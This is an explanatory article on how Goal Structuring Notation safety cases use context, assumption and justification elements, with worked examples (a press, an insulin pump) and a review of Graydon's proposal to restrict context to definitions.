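# Context and Assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation: How Safety Arguments Are Scoped and Whether the Scope Can Be Checked

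## What is a safety case, and how does Goal Structuring Notation draw one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and military equipment, often because a regulator or customer expects one before the system enters service. A widely repeated definition from the British defence standard Def Stan 00-056, still used in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety "for a given application in a given environment". The closing words set the scope. A machine press with a guard around its drive belts may be safe in a factory where trained operators use it, but dangerous in a workshop where people reach past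 the guard to clear jams.

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a term that covers arguments about any property. A security case, for instance, argues that a system is secure. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines assurance cases for services and organisations as well as systems. The standard comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network of engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators.

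A safety case needs both evidence and an argument that coherently explains what the evidence is meant to demonstrate. SCSC describes a problem of "evidence without argument", in which a project team gives the certification authority a collection of safety reports without that explanation. The argument also has to record the scope of the case. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists, among other things a case should communicate, the boundary of the system, the criteria for acceptable performance, any known deficiencies, the assumptions about how people will use and manage the system, and the limits within which the case remains valid.

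### Who writes, reviews and accepts a safety case

The organisation responsible for a system normally produces its safety case. In British defence projects, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires the delivery team to establish the case and maintain it throughout the system's life. Because a full case can contain a great many documents, the team also issues a safety case report, which summarises the argument and directs readers to the other documents.

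A committee makes the safety decisions on such a project. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* procedure requires five parties to be present for any decision: the person in the delivery team with delegated responsibility for safety, the project safety manager, the design organisation, a representative of the customer, and the author of the safety case report. The author therefore has to defend the case in front of the people who designed the equipment and the people who will receive it.

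A safety case may be accepted several times. SCSC lists acceptance of the safety concept and requirements, internal acceptance, acceptance by a customer, and approval by a regulator or similar authority. The case should also inform later decisions to change or retire the system, so its writers have to revise it as the design, the use or the available knowledge changes. The writers usually want the case to be accepted, and SCSC acknowledges that a writer who looks mainly for support for a claim gives readers less reason to trust the conclusion.

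### The notation and its history

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a diagram. According to *SmartGSN* (2024), a paper on a software tool for managing assurance cases, it is the most used graphical notation for the purpose. GSN is not compulsory, and the Ministry of Defence accepts cases in other forms, including plain text and a simpler diagram called a claim tree.

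Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, in the ASAM-II project. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on the structure of arguments and on software engineering methods that derive requirements from goals. Tim Kelly's 1998 York doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, set out a six-step method for building a diagram from the top down, which SCSC still teaches. Between 2007 and 2011, users from universities and industry agreed on a common standard, which they issued in November 2011. Version 2 followed in January 2018 with clarifications and minor corrections. Version 3, a larger revision issued in May 2021, added notation for arguing separately about how far to trust a step in the argument, and for recording challenges to an argument inside the diagram.

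No fourth version seems to have appeared. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation* web page lists none, and *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable model of the notation, still cited version 3 as its source after a revision in January 2026. Version 3's editors concede that they have not clearly explained how the new features interact with one another or with the older guidance, and they promise to address this in the next version.

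### Six elements and two links

A GSN diagram, or goal structure, consists of six kinds of element.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a sentence that is true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
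| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A reference to information, or a statement, that fixes what a claim covers |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left without support |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for making a claim or choosing an approach |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a GSN diagram. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the other goals, strategy or solution that support it, and from a strategy to the goals that carry it out. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Writers usually put support below a goal and context to either side, so a reader starts at the conclusion and works down towards the evidence.

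The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal in a loop would support itself. An element may have several parents, so the same inspection report can appear under two different claims. An arrow may not go directly from a strategy to a solution, because a strategy describes how goals relate to other goals, and evidence has to attach to a definite claim.

The logic of the argument is in the goals. SCSC advises that a reader should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without disturbing the argument, and compares a strategy to the note between two lines of algebra. In SCSC's example, the note "divide both sides by y" explains the step from 3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y to 3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17. The step works only if y is not zero, because when y is zero the first equation is true for every x and the second only for x = 17/5. The worked lines don't include this condition. In a goal structure,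 the writer would record such a condition in an assumption element.

### A worked example: the press

SCSC teaches the notation with a fictional automated press. The top goal, or overall claim, is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Three context elements attached to this goal refer to the press's design, its operation, and the plant. They specify which machine the claim is about, what operating it involves, and where it is operated.

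The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the claim that a system is acceptably safe as less powerful than the claim that it is acceptably safe within a named concept of operation.

The words "acceptably safe" have no context element. SCSC deliberately leaves them undefined, reasoning that the argument beneath the goal shows what they mean. Readers therefore have to work out from the lower levels how much risk is acceptable at the plant. This is slightly at odds with guidance from the same year, in which SCSC expects a case to communicate its acceptability criteria.

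The argument divides into two strategies below the top goal. One is "Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards", and its context is the list of those hazards. The other argues that the press complies with all applicable safety standards and regulations, and its context is the list of those rules. The writer must put forward one goal for each entry in these lists. The hazard list yields three goals, which claim that the team has sufficiently reduced the danger of the plunger trapping an operator's hands, of the drive machinery trapping the hands, and of the drive machinery trapping the upper body. The other list also yields three goals, which claim that the press complies with British regulations on work equipment and with the British law that enacts the European Machinery Directive, and that its programmable electronics comply with the international standard IEC 61508. The argument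 needs both strategies, because SCSC reads two strategies under one goal as a single inference that requires everything beneath it.

SCSC follows the hazard of hands in the drive machinery down to evidence. Two goals support the claim about it:

- A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Beneath this stands a goal that the design of the press provides adequate protection features, and beneath that a solution: an inspection report.
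- The press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. Beneath this there is only a note that it needs more explanation.

The fragment is a teaching aid, and its gap is deliberate. GSN marks such a gap with a hollow diamond at the foot of a goal or strategy that the writer has not yet developed. The branch that does reach evidence is also open to question. Its upper claim is that a cage is physically around the belts, but the claim directly above the inspection report is only that the design is adequate, and a press can have a cage in its drawings but not on the factory floor. SCSC recommends that the goal immediately above a solution should state unambiguously what that piece of evidence shows. "Adequate protection features" is too vague for that, and a reviewer would do well to ask what the inspector looked at.

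The press diagram contains no assumptions or justifications, though the SCSC tells writers to add them wherever a strategy depends on them. The SCSC gives examples of each elsewhere. A strategy that argues from the elimination of all hazards has the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". Another strategy divides responsibility for safety among components by safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how dependably a safety function must work. Its justification is that a standard for the industry permits the method.

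### Valid arguments, sound arguments and drawn arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. SCSC expects engineers to record claims in a growing safety case before they have the evidence. Until the evidence arrives, the argument may be "valid but unsupported", so the case is not yet sound. The goal about tampering with the cage still lacks its evidence in this way. SCSC adds that engineers must also look for evidence against such claims while working to support them, or the claims become self-fulfilling prophecies.

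Even if the plant has dealt with all three hazards on the list and complied with all three sets of rules, it does not follow that the press is acceptably safe. There may be a fourth hazard that nobody listed, such as a metal fragment thrown from the die. If the writer adds the assumption that the list contains every credible hazard, the step from the hazard goals to the top goal becomes much stronger. But the argument now depends on whether that assumption is true, and stating it adds no new information about the press.

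Engineers do not always distinguish "valid" from "true". When SCSC writes that assumptions must be "valid" for a claim to be valid, it evidently means that they must be true. A single statement cannot be valid in the logician's sense, because it has no premises, so it can only be true or false once the machine is running.

GSN records the argument an author asserts, and the reader must decide whether its support is adequate. As SCSC writes, "The use of GSN itself does not establish the truth of that argument." Version 3 of SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) gives this point more weight, stressing in its summary of changes that GSN needs a surrounding process of review and challenge to yield a good argument.

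The drawing can help reviewers identify the specific part of an argument they dispute. One of SCSC's introductory diagrams assigns SIL 4, the most demanding grade, to a primary protection system and SIL 2 to a secondary one. A reviewer can point to that allocation and ask whether anyone has shown that it suits the hazards, which could lead the author to add a justification.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly applied diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument leaves out than to examine what it contains. For example, the unfinished goal about the cage is easy to spot because it appears in the diagram with nothing beneath it, but a fourth hazard that the plant never identified would have no box.

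## What do context, assumption and justification elements do to a claim?

In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), context and assumption elements change the claim being made. A context sets the claim's scope, an assumption makes the claim conditional, and both apply to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy they are attached to. A justification leaves the claim unchanged and applies only to the element it is attached to. All three are attached by the same hollow arrow, so it is easy to mistake them all for side notes.

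| Element | Attached to a goal | Attached to a strategy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Defines or limits what the claim covers | Explains the strategy or defines its terms | The whole argument beneath |
| Assumption | The author makes the claim on condition that the statement is true | The author takes the statement as true in saying that the lower goals are enough | The whole argument beneath |
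| Justification | Gives the reason for including the claim, or for its wording | Gives backing for the approach | That element only |

### Context fixes the scope

SCSC says that nobody can judge whether a claim is true until its context is clear. One of its examples is the goal that contractors implemented a system in accordance with safety principles A to E. The reader needs to know what work counts as implementation, who the contractors were, and what the principles are. Two context elements refer to documents that define the work and the principles, and a third states that the contractors are a firm called BTR Construction. In GSN, context can be either a reference, written as a noun phrase, or a statement, written as a full sentence.

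A context applies to everything beneath it, so the writer does not repeat it, and nothing lower down may contradict it. The scope can still change between levels, and SCSC gives the word "software" as a likely case. Suppose a claim near the top concerns all the software in a system, but a context further down defines "software" as the application software. The argument beneath that context may be complete for the applications and contain nothing about the operating system. The upper claim then lacks part of its support, even though no individual element is wrong.

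Writers often split a large safety case into modules, which are separate goal structures that can support one another. Anyone joining two modules has to compare their contexts. In SCSC's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the module offered in support covers only Monday to Friday. The join fails even if the evidence for those five days is excellent.

### Assumptions set conditions, justifications give reasons

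An assumption attached to a goal means that the author makes the claim for a world in which the assumption is true. Attached to a strategy, it concerns the step from the lower goals to the upper one, as an assumption that the hazard list is complete would for the press. In logical terms, when goals G2 and G3 support G1 under an assumption A, the author asserts:

(G2 and G3 and A) → G1

This step depends on the assumption as much as on either of the goals, though the assumption sits at the side of the diagram with nothing beneath it.

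Inheritance saves space, but it can make an assumption easy to miss. Suppose an author attaches "Only trained staff operate the machine" to a goal near the top. Goals about the guard, the emergency stop and the cleaning routine may all depend on it without repeating it. When a diagram runs over several pages, SCSC asks the writer to copy the linking goal or strategy to the top of the next page, but doesn't mention copying the elements attached to it. A reviewer who starts at the page on cleaning has to trace the argument upwards to find out that it covers only trained staff. The rules for modules are stricter, because a module's published interface must include every context, assumption and justification in scope for a goal, even those attached to an element higher up.

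Justifications have no such reach, so a writer who needs the same reason elsewhere has to restate or relink it. If the reason does not fit in an oval, SCSC lets the writer replace the justification with an "away goal", which repeats a claim from another module and relies on the argument there. SCSC describes no equivalent for assumptions, but the permitted links would allow a writer to replace an assumption with an away goal in the same way.

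### Where the six-step method records them

At each level of Kelly's six-step method, the writer records the basis of the argument twice.

In step 2, after wording a goal, the writer collects the information a reader needs about the system, its surroundings, and the argument itself, such as definitions of terms. SCSC mentions only context elements at this step.

In Step 4, after choosing a strategy, the writer again defines any new terms with context elements, and now also adds assumptions and justifications. The assumptions record what the strategy takes for granted about the system, its operating context, its users or its environment. The justifications explain why the strategy is a suitable or adequate way to support the goal.

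A writer who follows these steps exactly will look for assumptions only when examining a strategy, although the rules also let a writer attach an assumption to a goal. Strategies are optional, so a writer may break a goal directly into smaller goals. With no strategy to examine at step 4, the writer is not prompted to ask what that breakdown takes for granted.

SCSC's second method, which builds an argument upwards from existing evidence, partly closes this gap. After adding each higher goal, the author looks back down and checks whether the step relied on any assumptions. A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to the combinations of component faults that could cause it, is a good place to find them. It may assume a mission length, a number of operating hours per year, and independence between the parts it models.

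### An assumption and an undeveloped goal

An assumption, defined as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", is similar to an undeveloped goal, which is a claim that the author has intentionally left undeveloped and marked with a hollow diamond beneath it. Both lack support, but the diamond means that someone has yet to write the supporting argument, while an assumption is complete without one.

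SCSC's review process includes an early check for claims that have neither argument nor evidence, and SCSC suggests that software could do some of it. An assumption passes this check, although an undeveloped goal fails it. In the press example, redrawing the unfinished goal about tampering as an assumption that the press halts safely would make the diagram look complete, even though nobody had tested the press.

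Redrawing an undeveloped goal as an assumption can also make more of the argument depend on an untested statement. An undeveloped goal supports only the goals directly above it, but every goal beneath an assumption may rely on it.

### Must an assumption be true?

SCSC requires assumptions to be true, but the notation gives the writer no way to show that they are. A SupportedBy arrow can start from a goal or a strategy, but not from an assumption. According to SCSC's guidance, an assumption "is asserted as true and therefore is not supported by further argument".

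Asserting an assumption as true does not explain why it needs no support, because an author also asserts every goal as true, and goals need support. An assumption differs because the author has decided to stop the argument there. The author may have stopped because the statement is obvious, because another team is responsible for it, or because no evidence exists, and the oval looks the same in all three cases.

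Version 3 lets reviewers challenge an assumption inside the diagram, using a dashed arrow called Challenges that can run from a goal or a solution to any element. The author can answer with a counter-challenge, which needs its own evidence. Evidence for an assumption can therefore enter the diagram only after somebody has objected to the assumption.

SCSC also goes too far in making a claim's validity depend on its assumptions. A false assumption removes the argument's reason for believing the claim above it, but the claim may still be true. SCSC asks authors to acknowledge when their evidence rests on assumptions that no longer hold, and to narrow their claims to fit.

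### Two ways to misuse a context element

SCSC illustrates the misuse of context with two diagrams. In both, the goal is that a system has a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ a year.

The first diagram attaches the system's fault tree to this goal as context. But the fault tree is there as a reason to believe the figure, so it is evidence and belongs in a solution. This mistake leaves the goal with nothing beneath it and turns the analysis into background that the rest of the argument must not contradict. A fault tree can still supply context elsewhere, because, as SCSC notes, the system model inside it can set the scope of the lowest claims. The same document can therefore appear twice, once for its result and once for its model.

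In the second diagram, the context reads "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. This is a statement about the system that could be false, not a definition of a term in the goal or a reference to a document. SCSC says an assumption would be more appropriate.

SCSC does not describe the system, so suppose that it has two redundant channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails in a given year with probability 9×10⁻⁴, and the system fails if both channels fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is:

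(9×10⁻⁴)² = 8.1×10⁻⁷

This meets the limit of 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that hit both, such as a flood, a shared power supply or the same mistake in both copies of the software. These shared causes contribute:

0.05 × 9×10⁻⁴ = 4.5×10⁻⁵

The other 95% of failures still have to coincide by chance, which adds:

(0.95 × 9×10⁻⁴)² ≈ 7.3×10⁻⁷

The total is about 4.6×10⁻⁵, or 46 times the limit. Every test of the individual channels could be flawless, because the only error is multiplying the two probabilities.

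| Share of failures that hit both channels | Yearly probability that both fail | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1×10⁻⁷ | 0.81 |
| 0.02% | 9.9×10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 1% | 9.8×10⁻⁶ | 9.8 |
| 5% | 4.6×10⁻⁵ | 46 |
| 10% | 9.1×10⁻⁵ | 91 |

The claim still holds if up to about 0.02% of failures are shared, or roughly one in 4,700. So the assumption can be strictly false while the claim remains true. But service experience could hardly establish so small a fraction, because at 9×10⁻⁴ failures a year, it would take more than five million years of channel operation to collect 4,700 failures. Better channels would not help much either, since with 5% of failures shared, each channel would have to be about 45 times more reliable to bring the system within the limit.

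Moving the sentence from a context to an assumption, as SCSC recommends, makes the dependence easier to see but does not change the arithmetic. In its guidance on building upwards from evidence, SCSC also says that checking back down the argument may reveal a need to demonstrate the absence of common causes. Demonstrating this requires a goal with evidence beneath it, which is the better choice for a claim as sensitive as this one. The goal should state a limit on the shared fraction, because "no common mode failures" is more than the claim needs and more than anyone could show.

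### How software stores the three elements

Tools that exchange assurance cases have to store these distinctions as data. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, publishes a common format for this called the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM). Each claim in SACM has a status label. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives the conversion between the two.

| GSN element | SACM equivalent | What the label means |
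|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim labelled "asserted" | The default; a supporting argument should follow |
| Undeveloped goal | Claim labelled "needsSupport" | Further argument or evidence is still to come |
| Assumption | Claim labelled "assumed" | The author takes it as true without support |
| Justification | Claim labelled "axiomatic" | True as it stands, with no need for argument |
| Context that states something | Claim labelled "axiomatic" | As above |
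| Context that refers to a document | Reference to an artefact | No claim, so no label |

An assumption and a goal are therefore the same kind of object with different labels. A writer turns one into the other by changing the label and supplying an argument. The format also distinguishes "not yet supported" from "never to be supported", which the two GSN definitions nearly blur.

Calling justifications "axiomatic" is odd, because that is a stronger status than "assumed", yet one of SCSC's sample justifications is that a particular industry standard permits a certain method. Anyone can look that up, and it may turn out to be wrong.

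The conversion also makes the second misuse more serious. Another tool will receive "System has no common mode failures" as something the author has assumed if it is in an assumption, but SCSC's description makes it axiomatic, a truth that needs no argument, if it is in a context. The conversion script that SCSC publishes with the description sets no label for context statements, which would leave them at OMG's default of "asserted", a label for claims that ought to have an argument behind them. How a misplaced assumption is labelled may therefore depend on whether a programmer followed the description or copied the script.

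According to SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), every claim in a GSN model has the label "asserted" before conversion, including the assumptions. Only the element type distinguishes assumptions from other claims, so a program that tried to list a case's assumptions by searching an unconverted file for the label "assumed" would find none.

### Assumptions that someone else can settle

Adelard, the company behind the assurance case software ASCE, defines an assumption a little differently, as a supporting proposition that "does not have support in this argument". This wording allows for support elsewhere. Adelard suggests using assumptions to indicate uncertainty, or when another party deals with the question.

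This eases the conflict in SCSC's rules. Somebody can have shown that an assumption is true without the proof appearing in the diagram that relies on it. For example, the maker of a pressure sensor cannot control what happens after delivery, so its safety case may assume that the sensor stays in calibration. The plant operator can make the same statement a goal in its own safety case and support it with maintenance records.

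The arrangement works only if the operator learns of the assumption and accepts it. If both safety cases are GSN modules, the published interface should include the assumption, and the people joining the modules have to check that the two sides agree. Without such modules, GSN does not require the maker to tell anyone about the assumption.

Adelard's two uses also differ for a reader, because in one nobody is sure whether the statement is true, and in the other somebody else is responsible for making it true. GSN draws the same oval for both and has no field for the name of the responsible party. A writer can put the name in the sentence, since SCSC allows assumptions to be as full as necessary. For example, a reviewer who reads "The plant's maintenance team recalibrates the sensor every year" instead of "The sensor is in calibration" knows whom to ask.

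## Is a context element a definition or a claim that needs checking?

A context element often contains only a document's title. SCSC's ban on using context to support a claim is easy to apply to a fault tree, but harder to apply to a box that reads "Hazard list". The writer may only be telling readers which hazards the argument covers, or may be claiming that the list contains every hazard. A reviewer needs to know which, because only the claim of completeness can be false.

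In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014), Patrick Graydon concluded that the official descriptions of GSN leave this question open. He was partly criticising his own work, because he had helped to devise a method that treats context as a claim.

### Three readings of one box

Graydon's example is the control system in one of SCSC's introductory diagrams. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, and one of its context elements reads "Control System Definition". The writer could mean three things by that phrase.

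| Reading | What the writer means | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The system in operation matches this document | A premise that may be false, so someone must check it |
| Identity | This is the system the argument is about | A clarification, neither true nor false |
| Look-up | Readers can find details here | Unclear, because a reader could look up anything |

If an installer fits a different valve from the one in the document, the match reading gives the argument a false premise. On the identity reading, no premise becomes false, because the argument is about the documented system, which nobody installed. On the look-up reading, the effect depends on whether a reader turns to the page about the valve.

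Graydon argues that the match reading conflicts with the official rules. SCSC forbids context that helps to establish a goal, and he thinks a statement that the system matches its definition would do so. He is interpreting the ban broadly, because such a match is not evidence of safety in the way a fault tree is. Without the match, however, the evidence may concern the wrong system.

Examples support both of the other readings. Kelly's thesis contains a context element that defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The control system's other context element, "Operating Role and Context", suits the look-up reading better, because the goal does not mention a role. Neither reading suits the list of component failure modes that Kelly attaches to a fault tree in the thesis. Graydon thinks the list is there to record where the tree's inputs came from.

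A discussion with Kelly suggested another possibility to Graydon, that lower goals may inherit the understanding a document gives the reader but not the document itself. The definition would then clarify "control system" in every lower goal without bringing the rest of the document into the argument.

### Context as a claim: assured safety arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two linked arguments, which together they called an assured safety argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, such as the quality of the testing. They thought mixing the two tends to produce long, rambling arguments whose weaknesses are easy to overlook.

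An assurance claim point connects the safety argument to the confidence argument. The writer draws a small black square on a link in the safety argument, names it, and writes a piece of the confidence argument for it. The square can go on the step from a goal to the goals beneath it, on the link to a solution, or on the link to a context or assumption element.

The confidence argument for a context link must show that the attached document is appropriate to the system and its use, and that it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. On this view, a writer who attaches a document is claiming that it is appropriate and trustworthy.

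Graydon objects that nobody could test for "appropriate" or "trustworthy" as Hawkins and colleagues describe them. From their examples he extracts two more definite claims about a document cited as context. The first, acceptable instantiation, is that the document is the kind of thing its title implies. The second, fitness for role, is that it has every property the argument beneath it needs. A hazard list must therefore be the list for this particular system, and it must be complete and correct.

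### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument covers five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the materials. The argument has one assurance claim point on the step from these hazards to the top goal and four on context elements.

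| Context element | What the confidence argument must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pump design documentation | It records the design accurately | The document differs from the pump |
| List of credible hazards | It is complete and correct | Someone left out or poorly defined a hazard |
| Patient types and usage environments | The details are accurate | Patients use the pump somewhere else |
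| Definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | They suit the claim | A hospital uses the pump in an unplanned way |

The last row suggests that definitions need checking too. A definition of routine use cannot be false, but if hospitals use the pump in ways the definition leaves out, the safety claim does not cover patients treated in those ways.

To assess whether the design documentation is trustworthy, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the word processor could have corrupted it and whether the writer has cited the right version. They consider the word processor an acceptable risk because nobody has reported relevant faults in it and because tests of the built pump would reveal an error in the document.

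On appropriateness, they consider the possibility that a patient alters the pump and the document no longer describes it. They answer that patients are generally considered responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. But the alarm is a safety feature of the pump, and by their own rule, claims about how the system controls risk belong in the safety argument. Someone who reviewed only the safety argument would miss this reason why the alarm matters.

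Further down, one context element is a full sentence stating that the possible delivery modes are basal infusion (a slow background dose), a dose for a meal or correction, and priming the pump. The argument about excess insulin has one goal for each mode, so it would be incomplete if there were a fourth. The sentence is phrased like a definition, but an engineer could find that it is false.

Two other context elements really are definitions, but they can still be misread. One defines commanded infusions as those that occur at the times and in the amounts the patient requests, and the other defines uncommanded infusions as all others. Some pumps take commands over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that the definitions may not make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker is commanded. Read literally, they make it uncommanded, because the patient did not request it. Engineers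 working on uncommanded infusions might still look only for leaks and motor faults, and leave the attacker's dose to colleagues working on commands.

### Two reviewers and one hazard list

Graydon worries most about readers who hold different views of context without knowing it. He imagines several reviewers dividing up a large argument. Reviewer A reviews the part where the writer attached the hazard list, takes the list as an explanation of the term, and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B reviews a lower part, takes the same element as a claim that the list is fit for its role, and assumes that someone has already checked it. Neither checks the list, and the system may go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

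He gives a similar example about the control system's operating context. A stakeholder reads in the attached document how people will use the system and assumes the review confirmed it. But the reviewer treated the document only as a limit on the claim and had no reason to ask whether people would stay within that limit.

Graydon's examples are thought experiments, and he reports no real review that failed in this way, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The risk also depends on what else the diagram contains. SCSC's control system diagram has an assumption beside the hazard list stating that all hazards have been identified, so Reviewer A would at least have seen a statement that could be false. The insulin pump's safety argument has no such assumption, and its writer relies on the context element, and on the confidence argument for it, to establish that the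 list is complete.

### Graydon's proposal

Graydon would restrict context elements to one job, which is to explain a term used in the argument. He calls the explanation an explication and sets rules for it:

- **Form:** The text reads "X: Y", where X is a phrase from the argument and Y is its meaning. Y should identify the relevant documents where appropriate.
- **Scope:** The meaning applies to the element to which the writer attaches it, to everything that supports that element within the same module, and to justifications and similar elements attached to any of these.
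- **Substitution:** Readers should understand the argument as if the meaning stood in place of the term.
- **Uniqueness:** A writer may not give a term two meanings that apply to the same element.
- **Non-circularity:** A writer may not define a term by itself, whether directly or through other terms.

He adds that writers should mark defined terms, for example with a different font or colour, and should avoid terms whose ordinary meaning could mislead. A definition of "safe" that permits frequent injuries would obey the other rules, but many readers would misunderstand the argument.

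The uniqueness rule would stop a writer from narrowing the meaning of "software" partway down an argument, as in SCSC's example. The writer would have to put "application software" in the lower goals, and a reviewer could see that those goals left out the operating system.

The substitution rule makes checking simpler. If a context element only gives the meaning of a term, nobody has to check whether it is true. The writer has to put anything that could be false somewhere else, usually in a goal.

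### The pump argument, rewritten

Graydon reworks the insulin pump to illustrate the rules. His three definitions for the top goal are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Insulin pump | The device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers |
| Adequately safe | Satisfying the definition of that phrase in the relevant standards or guidance |
| Routine use | Use according to the user's guide, to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines |

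"Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use" therefore means that the device in the design document, as shipped, meets a named standard's definition of adequate safety when people follow the user's guide to treat the listed conditions. SCSC, by contrast, leaves the argument to define "acceptably safe" in the press example. Graydon slightly breaks his own rules by using "adequately safe" in its own definition. He evidently means the phrase as the standard uses it, which quotation marks would have made clear.

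He also inserts a new goal beneath the top one, that all credible hazards are adequately managed. This separates the question of whether managing every hazard is enough to make the pump safe from the question of whether its makers have managed every hazard.

Graydon's biggest change is to the hazard list. The original strategy covers "credible hazards", but the new one covers "identified credible hazards", which a context element defines as those in the hazard log. The completeness of the log becomes a separate goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", next to the five goals about individual hazards. The writer now has to support that goal, perhaps with records of how the team searched for hazards and who took part.

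The three diagrams handle the completeness of the hazard list differently.

| Diagram | Where the writer puts completeness | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| SCSC's control system | An assumption beside the list | Nothing |
| Hawkins and colleagues' pump | The context element | A confidence argument, through an assurance claim point |
| Graydon's pump | A goal | Evidence in the main argument |

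No evidence can prove that a log is complete. But if an argument states the log's completeness as a goal and puts nothing beneath it, the goal fails SCSC's early check for unsupported claims, whereas a context element that only gives the log's title passes.

Graydon prefers to put completeness in an ordinary goal rather than a justification or an away goal, partly because he thinks the alternatives would affect a whole area of the argument, which would complicate reviews and later changes. This reason does not hold for justifications under Versions 2 and 3 of the standard, because justifications do not affect a whole area of the argument in those versions.

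### What the proposal costs

Graydon expects writers to need more words. A project may use one hazard log as a list of hazards, a record of their severity, and an indication of progress. A context element that names the log can now serve only one of these purposes, so the writer has to reword goals or attach several definitions. He considers the extra wording acceptable for the sake of clarity.

Under Graydon's proposal, writers could no longer attach a document simply as background, because every context item would have to be either an explanation of what the writer means or a claim that someone must check. The list of failure modes attached to Kelly's fault tree would become a confidence argument, linked to the tree through an assurance claim point.

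Because a definition can be vague even though it cannot be false, Graydon also wants reviewers to start looking for terms with several meanings, in general use or in the technical field, and asking for definitions that rule out the unintended ones.

Graydon's approach has another drawback, which he does not discuss. His definitions cover the pump as shipped and used according to the guide, so the claim excludes a pump that a patient has altered. Hawkins and colleagues had to say something about tampering because their method required them to ask whether the design document was still appropriate during use. In Graydon's version, tampering would come up only if somebody entered it in the hazard log or a reviewer asked whether the narrower claim was still the one patients needed.

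His definitions also cannot show that the factory builds pumps to the design. The goals about individual hazards must cover this, with evidence about the shipped pumps as well as the drawings. The same gap exists between the design of the press's safety cage and the cage on the factory floor.

Graydon supports the proposal by reworking one published example and by checking it against the uses of context he could find. The proposal offers an alternative for each of those uses, but he notes that there are very few published examples. He reports no trial in which reviewers worked with both kinds of context, so it is still unknown whether the rules would help them find more errors.

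### What SCSC changed afterwards

Graydon wrote that his proposal would fail if people chose not to adopt it, and the next two versions of SCSC's standard did not adopt it. The timing may have been a factor. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), the review group stalled in 2014, the year Graydon's paper appeared. SCSC took over the work in 2017 and issued Version 2 to publish corrections the group had already agreed. Version 2 has seven references, and Graydon's paper is not among them.

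The main sentences explaining context are identical in Versions 2 and 3. In both, a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", and a writer who refers to a document does not have to identify the term it explains. The editors did revise nearby text, dropping Version 2's sentence "The scope of an assumption is the entire argument" from Version 3.

An annex to Version 2 also gives context elements a wider role than Graydon would allow. SCSC discourages several older symbols there, and says that suitably worded context elements can replace nearly all of them. One of these symbols marks a problem with a goal, and SCSC's example is an in-service trial that reported failures contradicting the fault tree analysis. It would be dangerous for a reviewer to treat this counter-evidence as a definition. Since Version 3, writers have been able to record it as a challenge to the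 goal instead.

Version 3 made two changes that bear on Graydon's question. One forbids a goal from providing its own context, directly or indirectly. This resembles his ban on circular definitions, though it applies to goals rather than terms.

The more important change was the addition of assurance claim points. Hawkins and Kelly are among the contributors listed in Version 3, and Graydon is not. SCSC also separated the 2011 method's two questions about a document. A mark on the link now concerns whether the document is appropriate at that place in the argument, and a mark on the context element concerns whether the document is trustworthy. SCSC's copy of the insulin pump diagram has nine assurance claim points, up from five.

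Writers can also use assurance claim points to argue for an assumption before anyone has challenged it, by marking the link to it. They cannot mark the assumption itself, because SCSC allows marks only on elements that refer to a document or another artefact.

Version 3 is therefore closer to Hawkins and colleagues than to Graydon, since arguing for trust in a context makes sense only if the context could be wrong. But SCSC kept its ban on using context to support a claim, and assurance claim points are optional. Graydon's two reviewers could still disagree about a "Hazard list" without one in an argument that follows Version 3.

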